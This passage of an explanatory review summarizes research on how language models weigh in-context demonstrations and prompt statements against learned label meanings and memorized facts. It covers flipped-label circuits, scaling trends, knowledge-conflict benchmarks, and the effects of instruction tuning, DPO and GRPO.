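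These figures come from 96 sets of sentences, each presented with four pairs of labels: symbols, rare words, normal words and flipped words. The four tasks were to classify sentiment and to separate animals from food, English from Spanish, and questions from statements. A flipped prompt might label a sentence about a dog as "food".

Any pair of margins can be divided into R and P by arithmetic, so the division alone doesn't prove that the network has two separate mechanisms. Disabling parts of the network gives better evidence. Removing the MLP layers outside the circuit reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with normal word labels but only 1.1 with symbols, which suggests that much of the effect of word meaning comes from those layers. But removing so many layers could also do other damage that is worse for word labels.

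The researchers also tested whether the lookup heads could produce R on their own. At the last arrow, they replaced the outputs of all the other attention heads with those heads' outputs from a similar prompt. When only the heads found using arbitrary labels were left intact, about a quarter of R remained in Qwen and just under half in the other two models. A further search in Qwen found 110 more heads that matter when the labels are words. With all 189 heads intact, R was statistically indistinguishable from its normal value, while with a random set of the same size, none of R remained.

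This supports the account, but 189 heads are about 16% of the model's total. The whole network ran normally at every arrow except the last, so the result shows that these heads can read the stored labels, but not that the writers alone can store them. The researchers had also predicted that at most ten of the extra heads would be in the last eight layers, but they found 37 there.

### Why larger models follow the flip

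Gao and Gao also measured the combined effect of the readers, and that of the brakes on word meaning, in the four sizes of Qwen3 base model whose margins appeared earlier. All figures except the number of parameters are in nats, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Parameters | R | P | Normal margin (R + P) | Flipped margin (R − P) | Combined effect of readers | Brakes' hold on word meaning |
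|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | 2.18 | −0.03 | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 3.30 | +0.14 | 2.60 | 2.06 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 5.40 | +0.35 | 4.69 | 3.61 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 6.74 | +1.05 | 5.94 | 4.03 |

From the smallest model to the largest, R rose by 2.83 nats and P by 1.75, so the flipped margin rose by the difference, 1.08 nats, from −0.03 to +1.05. Most of this rise came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, where R grew by about a nat and P by only a third of a nat.

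The last two columns sum the effects of disabling heads one at a time. The readers column includes every head that lowered the margin when disabled, and the brakes column includes every head that increased P when disabled. All four models had readers, brakes and the gate, and the gate's effect showed no steady trend with size. The researchers conclude that following flipped labels requires only a shift in the balance between existing components, not a new one. On this view, the ability that Jerry Wei and colleagues found only in large models was already present in small ones but too weak to override what they had learned.

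This explanation fits the four Qwen models well, but tests on OLMo-2, a family with published training checkpoints, complicate it. Using prompts without repeated labels, the researchers found that the 7-billion-parameter model learned to match new sentences to labels by class, while the 1-billion-parameter model never did, even after 4 trillion tokens of training. Within that family, the larger model seems to have gained a component that the smaller one lacked. But the tests used only thirty prompts per checkpoint, and Qwen3's smallest model shows that about a billion parameters can be enough for this kind of matching.

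The combined effect of the brakes on word meaning rises with the flipped margin at every step up in model size, but so do R, P and the combined effect of the readers. The pattern is therefore weak support for the special role that Gao and Gao also give the brakes. The sizes of the increases don't match closely either. Between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the brakes' combined effect grew by 1.55 nats and the flipped margin by 0.21. Between 4 and 8 billion, the effect grew by only 0.42 and the margin by 0.70. The researchers also examined 640 heads in each of the two larger models but 288 in each of the smaller ones, so they had more chances to find brakes in the larger models.

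A brake on word meaning helps the flipped label only if it suppresses the usual answer (P) more than the demonstrated one (R). In one test on SmolLM3 and Llama, removing a group of late heads that the researchers regard as brakes raised the flipped margin by 0.4 nats, so those heads must have been suppressing R more than P. To establish the proposed role, researchers would have to disable the brakes on word meaning in the 8-billion-parameter model and see whether it then behaved like a smaller one.

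Cho and colleagues suggest a different reason for the effect of model size. They found that a wrong label makes the class of its sentence harder to decode from the label token, as if "negative" partly erased the information that the sentence was positive. Larger models have longer internal vectors, so they may keep a label's meaning more separate from the sentence's content, and flipped labels would then damage that content less. This could be one cause of the growth in R, but they inferred it from results on wrong labels and didn't measure how much label meaning and sentence content overlap at different model sizes.

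### After instruction tuning

In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, R was 7.30 nats and P was 6.75, both roughly two and a half times as large as in the base model. The normal margin would therefore be about 14 nats, but the flipped margin would be only 0.55, up from 0.35 before tuning. Gao and Gao had expected P to rise and R to stay the same.

When the researchers kept only the 189 heads found in the base model, the tuned model retained 79% of R, so the lookup seems to have largely survived the additional training. They also report that tuning strengthened the brakes, because removing a group of middle-to-late heads now raised P by 4.9 nats instead of about 2. But R and P themselves grew by the same factor of two and a half. A general sharpening of the model's probabilities would multiply R, P and the effect of removing the heads while leaving the model's preferred answers unchanged,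 so this result isn't clear evidence of a separate change to the brakes.

Jerry Wei and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models followed flipped labels less than their base versions did. The Qwen result doesn't reproduce that difference. The ratio of P to R rose only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.92, and P and R are both so large that the 0.55 nats between them is smaller than the uncertainty in either.

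### How far the account reaches

Most of the experiments used two classes, short sentences and one-token labels. The complete account covers prompts with up to twelve demonstrations and models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested the attention formula with up to six classes, but they traced flipped labels only through two-class tasks. With two classes, a copied label is either the usual one or its opposite, so the account doesn't explain why models have more trouble with rotated labels.

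Gao and Gao wrote down many of their predictions before collecting the data, which makes the failed ones informative. Besides the failures already described, they expected the 1.7-billion-parameter model to have a negative flipped margin, but it was +0.14, with an interval that included zero. They also expected the total effect of the brakes on the margin to rise with every increase in size, but it rose from 0.82 to 3.76 nats over the first three sizes and then fell to 3.27. They correctly predicted the overall shift from P towards R but were less accurate about how the individual components would behave.

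### What this means for the four explanations

The view that separate parts of the network compete gains the most support. The demonstrations and word meaning push the answer in different directions, largely through different parts of the network, and whichever has the larger total effect determines the answer. But the version where a few heads decide the outcome looks much less plausible for these models, because the lookup involves dozens of reader heads, none of them essential.

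Larger Qwen models did follow flipped labels more, which is the main observation behind the view that large models learn the new rule. There is now much less support for the idea that this ability appears suddenly with size. "Learning a rule" may also be the wrong description, because Gao and Gao found no step in which the network detects that the labels are flipped. The network can get the right answer by finding similar examples and copying their labels.

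The strict selection account fits the results poorly, because changing the class of a single demonstration moved the margin by almost 3 nats. A looser version has some support. The models never learned to label words by their third letter or by whether their length was odd or even, and the researchers couldn't find these properties in the activations at the last arrow. When they inserted a class signal at the matching labels and the last arrow, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. This suggests that examples can attach new labels to distinctions the network already makes but can't easily create new ones. The evidence is limited because the researchers supplied the classification themselves in that test.

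The results are mixed for the Bayesian account. R and P add together, much as evidence and a prior do in log-odds. But evidence should accumulate with each example, and a model with a fixed total amount of attention has trouble accumulating it. That limit could instead produce diminishing returns, which Bigelow and colleagues had to account for by adding a discount to their formula. Gao and Gao measured R and P only in prompts with twelve demonstrations. Repeating the measurement at several prompt lengths would show whether R grows while P stays constant, as the simplest Bayesian account predicts.

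A lookup may also explain a result that Liu considers awkward for the Bayesian view. When seven of eight demonstrations had the label "cat" and one had the label "dog", Qwen3-8B classified 42% of dog descriptions correctly. When the last label also became "cat", accuracy fell to zero. Liu suggests that a Bayesian learner would have to cross some threshold at that point. If the model answers by copying labels, a simpler explanation is that it can answer "dog" only when at least one demonstration has that label.

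## Whether larger models favour the context or their memory

When the examples in a prompt have flipped labels, larger models tend to follow the prompt more. When the prompt makes a false statement about a fact, such as "The capital of Poland is London", they tend to follow it less and give the memorized answer instead. Both trends appear in the Qwen3 base models, so the contrast isn't an accident of comparing different models. Gao and Gao measured the flipped-label margins, and *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reports tests of the same four sizes on false statements.

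| Parameters | Flipped labels: average margin | False statements, six kinds of fact: in-context answers | False statements, capitals only: memorized answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −0.03 nats | 89% | 14% |
| 1.7 billion | +0.14 nats | 77% | 13% |
| 4 billion | +0.35 nats | 61% | 21% |
| 8 billion | +1.05 nats | 39% | 23% |

### Thirty-one models and six kinds of fact

Longpre and colleagues formally defined this kind of conflict in 2021, in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, and proposed a remedy based on further training. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that the capitals prompt is essentially what Longpre and colleagues called corpus substitution. In 2023, Yu and colleagues found that larger models gave the memorized capital more often, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters. This happened first for the countries mentioned most in the training text, then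 for rarer ones as the models grew.

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals test on 31 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 47,299 prompts about 218 countries and also tested five other kinds of fact. The table gives Spearman's correlation, which here compares the models' ranking by size with their ranking by number of memorized answers. It would be +1 if larger models always gave more memorized answers than smaller ones, and about zero if size made no consistent difference.

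| Kind of fact | Average share of memorized answers | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Official language of a country | 58% | +0.43 |
| Capital of a country | 30% | +0.48 |
| Headquarters of a company | 7% | +0.77 |
| Sport of an athlete | 22% | +0.80 |
| Author of a book | 18% | +0.81 |
| Founder of a company | 7% | +0.81 |
| All six | 24% | +0.53 |

The trend is clearest in the Qwen3 base models, where the correlation averages +0.85 across the six kinds of fact. In Pythia the average is +0.50. For capitals, Pythia's share of memorized answers rose from 3% in the smallest model to 64% at 2.8 billion parameters, then fell to 34% at 6.9 billion and recovered to only 44% at 12 billion. Yu and colleagues had stopped at 2.8 billion, where the share peaks. The Ministral-3 correlations mean little because that family has only three sizes.

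### Small models that never knew the fact

Fouilhé and colleagues also asked for each fact without any false statement in the prompt, to check whether the models had memorized it. Recall rose from 13% to 53% across the Pythia sizes and from 28% to 64% across the Qwen3 base sizes. No GPT-2 model, and no Pythia model of up to 2.8 billion parameters, could say who wrote any of the books in the test. When these models repeated a false author from the prompt, they had no memorized answer for it to override.

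This probably explains much of the size trend. The correlations are lowest for languages and capitals, which models of 1.4 billion parameters and up nearly always knew (at least 85% recall). They are much higher for the other four kinds of fact, where larger models had learned many facts that smaller ones lacked. It doesn't explain all of the trend, since the Qwen3 base models answered with the memorized capital 13% of the time at 1.7 billion parameters and 28% at 14 billion. Recomputing the correlations with only the facts that each model knew would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report this.

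In another test, the researchers changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is *not* London". Pythia-160M preferred the false city on 96% of prompts with the original statement and on 97% with the negated one. For Pythia-12B, the figure fell from 51% to 9%. The smallest model apparently follows the context only by copying the city from it, whether or not the statement is negated.

### Frequency, further training and wording

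Yu and colleagues found that models keep to what they learned about frequently mentioned countries when the context contradicts it. Fouilhé and colleagues confirmed this in 17 of their 31 models, using general word frequencies in place of counts from the training text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that all five models it tested followed the context less often when it contradicted popular facts, although most of them still followed it at least 95% of the time.

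The frequency effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The 14B result is weak evidence, because that model gave the memorized capital only about 1% of the time, too rarely to show a difference between common and rare countries. Its base version is more informative. It gave the memorized capital 25% of the time for the rarest tenth of countries and 24% for the most common tenth. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly. But the 8-billion-parameter base model was reportedly trained on the same amount of text, 36 trillion tokens, and it gave the memorized capital 9% of the time for the rarest tenth and 41% for the most common. If firm storage explains the 14B base model's result, it must require a large model as well as a lot of text.

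Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, shifted the balance in different directions:

| Change in memorized answers after post-training (percentage points) | Capitals | All six kinds of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −10.0 | −12.7 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | +41.4 | +20.9 |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning | −13.8 | −5.0 |

The change was much larger in some individual models. On book authors, post-training lowered the share of memorized answers by 60 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 62 in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct. All models received the same plain text, without the formatting that assistants normally get, and had to answer within ten tokens. This made the comparison even, but it left reasoning models no room to reason before answering.

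The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. With "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", Qwen3-14B never preferred the memorized capital. It preferred it 71% of the time when the prompt ended with "The capital of Poland is", and 95% of the time with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". "Of course" presumably makes the commonly accepted answer more likely. Larger Pythia models were also more sensitive to wording. The gap between the best and worst of five wordings rose from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest. A size trend found with one wording may therefore not hold with another. In the post-trained Qwen3 models, the question form gave almost no trend for capitals (+0.14).

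Text between the statement and the question had large effects too. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells raised the share of in-context answers from 29% to 93%. The same passage lowered it by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the smallest Ministral-3 base model, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

### How both trends can be true

One difference between the two tests is the amount of evidence. A flipped-label prompt usually contains a dozen or more demonstrations that all agree, while the standard capitals prompt contains one bare sentence. Fouilhé and colleagues also tried a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the false claim. This raised in-context answers in all 31 models, and it removed the size trend in the Qwen3 base family:

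| Parameters | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 89% | 95% |
| 1.7 billion | 77% | 96% |
| 4 billion | 61% | 95% |
| 8 billion | 39% | 97% |
| 14 billion | 40% | 96% |

Repeating the false sentence also worked. When it appeared twice, every Pythia model preferred the false city on 85% to 97% of prompts. So larger models seem less likely than smaller ones to follow a weakly supported claim, but they do follow a better supported one. This is good evidence that the amount of support matters, but the extra support only made the trend with size disappear. The result doesn't show that larger models follow false facts more than smaller ones, and it couldn't, because every model was near 100%.

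One example with a flipped label affects a model much less than one false sentence about a capital, because the model can copy its answer from the false sentence. Krishna Kumar tested eight models on film reviews, and none scored more than 6 points lower after one review with a flipped label than after one with the correct label.

The priors also differ. Even the smallest Qwen3 model has learned what "positive" and "negative" mean, and word meaning affects its answers about as strongly as the demonstrations do. With facts, a small model may have no prior at all, as is the case for book authors. As models grow, the demonstrations gain influence relative to a prior that even the smallest model had, whereas a false statement contradicts a prior that is still forming.

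This suggests that, for both flipped labels and facts, the prompt and the prior get stronger with size, and the trend depends on which grows faster. Gao and Gao measured both for flipped labels, but the explanation is still a conjecture for facts. One could test it with the same sum-and-difference method, by running each capitals prompt once with the true city in the statement and once with the false one. If the explanation is right, memory should grow faster than the statement's effect across the Qwen3 sizes.

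Scoring also contributes, because a weak model's failures are scored in opposite ways on the two tests. In the flipped-label test, a model that can't learn from the demonstrations answers by word meaning, which is scored as following the prior. In the capitals test, a model that can't recall the capital copies the city in the prompt, which is scored as following the context. Part of each trend therefore comes from larger models being more capable. The task also matters. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models relied more on memory when the passage was less plausible, which helped or hurt depending on whether the task called for memory or the passage.

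I think the amount of evidence and the growth of factual knowledge are the best supported of these explanations, because Fouilhé and colleagues varied the first directly and measured the second. Neither explanation requires larger models to generally favour the prompt or their memory.

### Accuracy and average margin below 12 billion parameters

Krishna Kumar concludes that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters can't override label meanings, while Gao and Gao report positive flipped margins in models of 1.7 billion parameters and up. Krishna Kumar's override rates are uninformative, but the accuracy figures need explaining. On film-review sentences, only two of the eight models gave the flipped label more than half the time after eight demonstrations.

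Both results can be right, because an average margin can be positive even when most answers follow the prior. If four prompts have margins of +5, −1, −1 and −1 nats, the average is +0.5, but the model follows the flipped rule on only one of them. More commonly, a small average means a split close to even. If margins were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 nats (my assumption), the model would give the flipped label 64% of the time with an average of +1.05 and 55% of the time with an average of +0.35. The Llama 3.1 8B base model gave the flipped label for 63% of film-review sentences, 59% of longer film reviews and 65% of possible hate speech, but only 40% of question pairs.

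The prompts differed as well. Gao and Gao used more demonstrations, some easier tasks and no instruction to classify normally.

The flipped-label trend also isn't uniform in Krishna Kumar's data. For three sizes of instruction-tuned Gemma 3, the table gives the difference in accuracy, measured against the true labels, between prompts with eight normal demonstrations and prompts with eight flipped ones.

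| Parameters | Film-review sentences | Longer film reviews | Hate speech | Question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 17 points | 24 points | 37 points | 10 points |
| 4 billion | 9 points | 11 points | 12 points | 5 points |
| 12 billion | 30 points | 38 points | 32 points | 19 points |

The middle model moved least on every task. The smallest model may have moved more because its prior was weak. Without demonstrations, it classified 49% of film-review sentences correctly, no better than guessing, while the 4-billion-parameter model got 94%. This would fit the idea that the strength of the prior competes with the strength of the context, although the smallest model may have misunderstood the instruction.

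### Frontier models

The evidence on the frontier models of 2026 comes from different kinds of test. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six of these models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The six scored from 52 (GLM-5.1) to 65 (GPT-5.5) out of 100, and four smaller open models scored 41 to 44.

Those scores mostly measure how well a model explains causes and effects. The closest thing to a memory conflict is what the researchers call premise drift, in which an answer departs from the supposed world. Among answers that scored below 60, it occurred in 15% for GPT-5.5, 30% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 36% to 39% for the other four. The paper gives no such rates for the smaller models. On IfQA, an older set of short questions with a false premise, the same six models got 90% to 93% right, so they can evidently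 reason from a false premise when the question is short. But what-if questions openly ask a model to suppose something, so they don't test whether it would accept a falsehood presented as fact.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. The study kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, so ignorance can't explain the results. In one case, a patient with a stab wound needs fluid drained from around the heart, but a document with citations recommends draining the chest cavity.

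The models gave the document's false answer most of the time on every question set except FaithEval, whose passages contain claims that are more obviously false. Only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict, but models were much more likely to keep the right answer when they did. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept the right answer most often, while Gemini's rate was closer to those of the two open models.

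This doesn't clearly extend the trend for facts, because the five models differ in training as well as size, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of theirs. The series that Fouilhé and colleagues tested ends at 32 billion parameters. For flipped labels, the PaLM series from 2023 reached 540 billion, but those models are old. No published size series seems to cover the frontier models of 2026 on either test, so we don't know whether either trend continues that far.

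## How training shifts the balance

Models of similar size can differ greatly in how readily they follow the prompt, so training must matter as well as size. Retraining a large language model many times to find out why would be too expensive, so most of the evidence about pretraining comes from small networks and artificial data.

### Learning to use the context

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to label handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth image for the network to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels in its weights. In many sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the network could also copy the label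 of a matching image. The researchers called these sequences bursty because a character appears several times close together, as a person's name does in a news story.

They then tested the two strategies separately. To test learning from the sequence, they used new characters and labeled them 0 and 1 at random. To test memory, they used a familiar character that had not appeared earlier in the sequence.

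A higher share of bursty sequences made the network better at learning from the sequence and worse at memorizing characters. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. In these experiments, networks were good at both only when a few characters were very common and most were rare, as with words in natural language. With the right degree of skew, the network memorized the most common characters and could still learn new ones from the sequence. This resembles the effect of frequency that Yu and colleagues later found with capitals.

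### An ability that appears and then fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained similar networks for up to 50 million steps. The ability to learn from the sequence appeared and then faded, even though every training sequence was bursty and copying would always have worked. The training loss, which measures the network's error, kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the ability fading.

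Deeper networks lost the ability too. A penalty on large weights seemed to preserve it, but those networks memorized little or nothing. The decline was gentler in networks with longer internal vectors, which suggests that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced the effect in a network small enough to analyze in detail (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025). The network had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. Each sequence contained two labeled images and a query, drawn from 12,800 characters.

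The researchers used flipped labels to test which strategy dominated. Suppose training always gave character A the label 24 and character B the label 25. The test sequence labels A as 25 and B as 24, then shows another A. The network answers 25 if it follows the sequence and 24 if it follows its training. Early in training, it mostly followed the sequence. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and the balance shifted toward the labels from training. By the end, the network gave the label from training essentially every time.

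The network's final strategy still relied partly on the sequence. When the sequence included the right label, even beside the wrong character, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time, but it did barely better than chance when the right label was missing. The sequence supplied the possible labels, and training determined the choice between them, much as in the selection account.

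The change took place almost entirely in the first layer. At first, its heads attended to the previous token, so each label carried information about the image before it. Heads in the second layer then copied the label whose image matched the query. Later, the first-layer heads attended to the current token instead, and the second layer copied whichever label training had paired with the query. To check this, the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into copies of the network saved earlier. For copies saved after the first stage of training, these hybrids behaved like the original network at the same point, including when it followed the sequence.

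Because the strategies share a layer, learning one can help with the other. A new network learned very slowly when the researchers trained it on data it could solve only by following the sequence, but it learned quickly when they gave it the finished second layer from the first experiment. That layer came from a network that had once followed the sequence, so they repeated the test with layers from a network whose training data never allowed that strategy. Layers from the middle of that network's training still helped, but very early and very late ones did not.

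Singh and colleagues summarized the interaction in a simple model, which in words is

loss = (error of context strategy + *μ*) × error of memory strategy + *α* × overlap.

The two errors depend partly on shared parameters. The constant *μ* gives the context strategy a small permanent disadvantage, and *α* sets the penalty for using the first layer in both ways at once. The memory strategy has more parameters to learn, so it develops more slowly. If *μ* is above zero, the loss can reach zero only when the memory strategy is perfect, and the penalty then eliminates the context strategy. If *μ* is zero, the context strategy can bring the loss to zero first, and training then stops changing the network.

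In the real network, the disadvantage could come from matching, because two people draw the same character differently, which makes finding a match in the sequence harder than recalling a fixed label. To test this, the researchers made the matching image identical to the query, and the network kept following the sequence to the end of training. The same change had the same effect in a 12-layer network. These results support the explanation well, because the idea for the experiment came from the model.

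None of these networks learned from ordinary text. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the many rare words in natural language may delay the decline, which could be why nobody had yet reported it in large language models.

### When the text is sometimes wrong

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer on biographies of 50,000 invented people, then showed it biographies that contradicted what it had learned. They also tested whether it could use a biography in the prompt to answer questions about a person it hadn't seen in training.

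| Training documents | Answer in a conflict | Use of the prompt for new people |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact appears once | memory | not learned |
| Each fact appears twice | prompt | learned |
| Twice, with 1% of first mentions wrong | prompt early in training, memory later | 31.5% correct at the end |
| The same, with a few people very common and most rare | memory for common people, prompt for rare ones | 84.0% correct at the end |

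If documents never contradict themselves, copying an earlier statement is always correct. With a 1% error rate, memory becomes more accurate than copying once the network has learned a fact well enough. But the network then gets less practice at using the prompt and becomes worse at it, even for people it has never seen. People who rarely appear in the training data keep the ability useful, because the network never learns enough about them to rely on memory alone.

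Kim and colleagues found a similar sequence in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models favored the prompt early in pretraining and shifted towards memory later, with larger models shifting further. Unlike the small network, Pythia-6.9B remained good at using the prompt for new facts. These results are weaker evidence about the cause because nobody varied Pythia's training text.

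### Same accuracy, different cues

Liao and Liang (2026) show in *Shortcut Before Circuit* that the training data don't always determine which strategy a network ends up with. They trained small transformers on documents in which a fact changes. For example, a document might state three times that Ann's office is room 4, then once that it is room 9, and finally ask for her office. The right answer is the most recent value, room 9, which is also the value stated least often. Choosing the most recent value and choosing the least frequent one gave the same answer on every training document.

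To tell them apart, the researchers edited test documents so that room 4 appeared once and room 9 three times. Room 9 was still the most recent value, but room 4 was now the rarest. They measured how often this edit raised the odds of room 4 relative to room 9, a change one would expect if the model relied on rarity.

Training used three random seeds for each of 25 combinations of settings, and all 75 resulting models answered at least 99.9% of ordinary test questions correctly. But in 13 of the 25 combinations, the share of documents on which the edit favored the older value differed by more than 30 percentage points between seeds. In the most extreme case, the share was 10% in one model, 48% in another and 98% in the third.

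The timing was much more consistent. Before they learned to look up facts, many models copied the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document, a shortcut that was right at most a third of the time. They started looking up facts after about 4,000 to 6,000 training steps when the old value appeared three times, but after about 400 steps when it appeared sixteen times.

Liao and Liang conclude that the data determine when a mechanism appears, but not which one. That is slightly too strong, because on average their models relied more on rarity as the number of repetitions rose from three to twelve. The data affected how likely each outcome was, even though they didn't determine the result of a single run.

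This experiment sets cues *within* the prompt against each other. Ann's office changes from one document to the next, so the model has no memorized answer to override. The runs varied because training favored neither rule. In the networks that Singh and colleagues studied, by contrast, the memory strategy had a small advantage, and training eventually favored it. Still, researchers usually have only one training run of a large language model to study, so they can't easily tell which of its preferences would reappear in a second run.

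### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a base model on requests paired with suitable answers. In the flipped-label tests by Jerry Wei and colleagues, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, never scored clearly below 50%.

With unrelated labels, however, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM of the same size and almost matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning made the model better at learning new labels from examples but strengthened the influence of label meaning even more. This is plausible because the tuning examples used ordinary words in their usual sense, whereas symbol tuning uses arbitrary labels so that models learn to rely on the examples instead. But in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B both effects grew by about the same factor, so the result may not be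 general.

False statements about facts gave a very different result. Kim and colleagues compared two base models with versions tuned on Tulu, a collection of instructions and answers.

| Model | Memorized answers, before and after tuning | Answers from the prompt, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 87% → 18% | 5% → 78% |
| OLMo-7B | 55% → 21% | 39% → 72% |

Tuning made both models much more likely to follow the prompt. However, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that reliance on the prompt rises early in tuning and then falls, while scores on standard benchmarks keep improving. They observed this in the Llama, Mistral and Pythia families and with several tuning datasets, including Tulu.

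Their explanation relies on a difference between two kinds of training example. If a passage describes an unknown company and the question asks who founded it, the model needs the passage to answer. If a passage about Albert Einstein comes with a question about his birthplace, the model may have already learned the answer. Early in tuning, the model makes large errors on the first kind, and attending to the passage reduces them. Later, more of the remaining improvement comes from the second kind, where the model can also use what it has already learned, and this shifts attention away from the passage.

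Goyal and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations. Reliance on the prompt still fell after they removed any overlap between the tuning and test facts, so the model was not just memorizing the answers. It also fell when they used only the roughly 30% of the Alpaca dataset that came with a passage, so a shortage of passages can't be the whole cause. Adding examples with false passages helped, but only on tasks similar to those examples.

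*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) puts more weight on the shortage of requests that depend on earlier text. It reports that three tuning datasets contained few such requests, and that marking them during tuning improved performance on tasks that require earlier text. Both causes could contribute, since a model gets little practice relying on a passage if most requests have none and many passages contain only facts it already knows.

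The results from Goyal and colleagues don't necessarily contradict those from Kim and colleagues. If reliance on the prompt rises during tuning, then falls but stays above its starting level, comparing the model only before and after tuning will show just the increase.

### Reinforcement learning and preference training

Developers often follow instruction tuning with training that rewards good answers. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, compared three methods, starting from the same instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B:

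- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** gives the model answers to imitate.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** gives it pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred one relatively more likely.
- **Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

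They trained nine versions and tested them on 1,089 questions that the original model could answer from memory. Each question came with a passage that supported a false answer. Among answers that matched either the passage or the model's memory, the original model followed the passage 55.8% of the time.

The five GRPO versions raised this by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. SFT raised it by 2.5 points when the training data had no conflicting passages, and by 6.2 points when most of the data contained them. DPO raised it by 8.7 points, and from 59% to 96% on questions similar to its own training data.

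These results don't show that reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach a model to follow the prompt. Four of the GRPO versions did not directly reward following a passage over memory. A fifth did, and it gained only 0.8 points. However, GRPO learns from differences in reward among a group of answers to the same question, and about 61% of the training questions produced no useful difference. The methods also used different data and amounts of training. Gupta and Gupta limit their conclusion to the recipes they tested and cite other studies in which more direct rewards worked.

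They mainly asked whether the gains came from new parts of the network or from existing ones. They disabled each of the original model's 336 attention heads in turn and identified the eight that mattered most when the passage conflicted with memory. Repeating this for six of the trained versions, they found seven or eight of the same heads each time. None of these heads were among the top eight for an ordinary recall task, so the overlap doesn't just reflect heads that matter for every task.

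They also looked for a direction in the original model's residual stream that distinguished following the passage from following memory, using the same subtraction of averages that Bigelow and colleagues used for steering. Adding this direction to the original model raised its rate of following the passage from 47% to 57% on a smaller set of questions, with little change in its general abilities. DPO reached 76% on the same questions, so steering reproduced 35% of DPO's gain without training.

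Subtracting the direction from the trained models also had a large effect. The DPO model then followed the passage 43% of the time, compared with 70% when the researchers subtracted a random direction of equal length. For the SFT model trained mostly on conflicts, the figures were 27% and 67%. The original model followed the passage 47% of the time on a similar set of questions, far above 27%, so the subtraction must have removed some of the model's original ability as well as the gain from training. It also left more answers that didn't clearly follow either source. The test shows that the trained models still depend on the direction, but it doesn't show that training worked mainly by strengthening it.

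The head comparison and the steering results make it likely that training reused existing parts of the network. Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that these results don't rule out new parts, and steering accounts for only about a third of DPO's gain. The parts they call "pre-existing" were present in a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show whether pretraining produced them.

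### Why findings about post-training conflict

In the tests on 31 models, post-training made Qwen3 more likely to accept false statements and Ministral-3 Instruct less likely. These results need not conflict, because the same post-training procedure can have opposite effects with different data. Kim and colleagues showed this by briefly training their small network a second time, on biographies of 1,000 people. When the biographies contained no errors, a network that had learned to rely on its memory followed the prompt more. When some of the facts were wrong, a network that had always followed the prompt began to rely on its memory, and higher error rates made the shift stronger.

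Training can also change which passages a model follows. Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, found that SFT made four models favor passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. DPO then reversed these preferences in Llama-3.2-1B but strengthened the preference for similar wording in Llama-3.1-8B. In the larger model's DPO data, the preferred answers shared noticeably more words with the question than the rejected ones did, while the smaller model's data were nearly balanced. The two models also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. But if training creates such preferences, the same training could show a gain on a test with short, simple passages and a loss on one with long, difficult passages.

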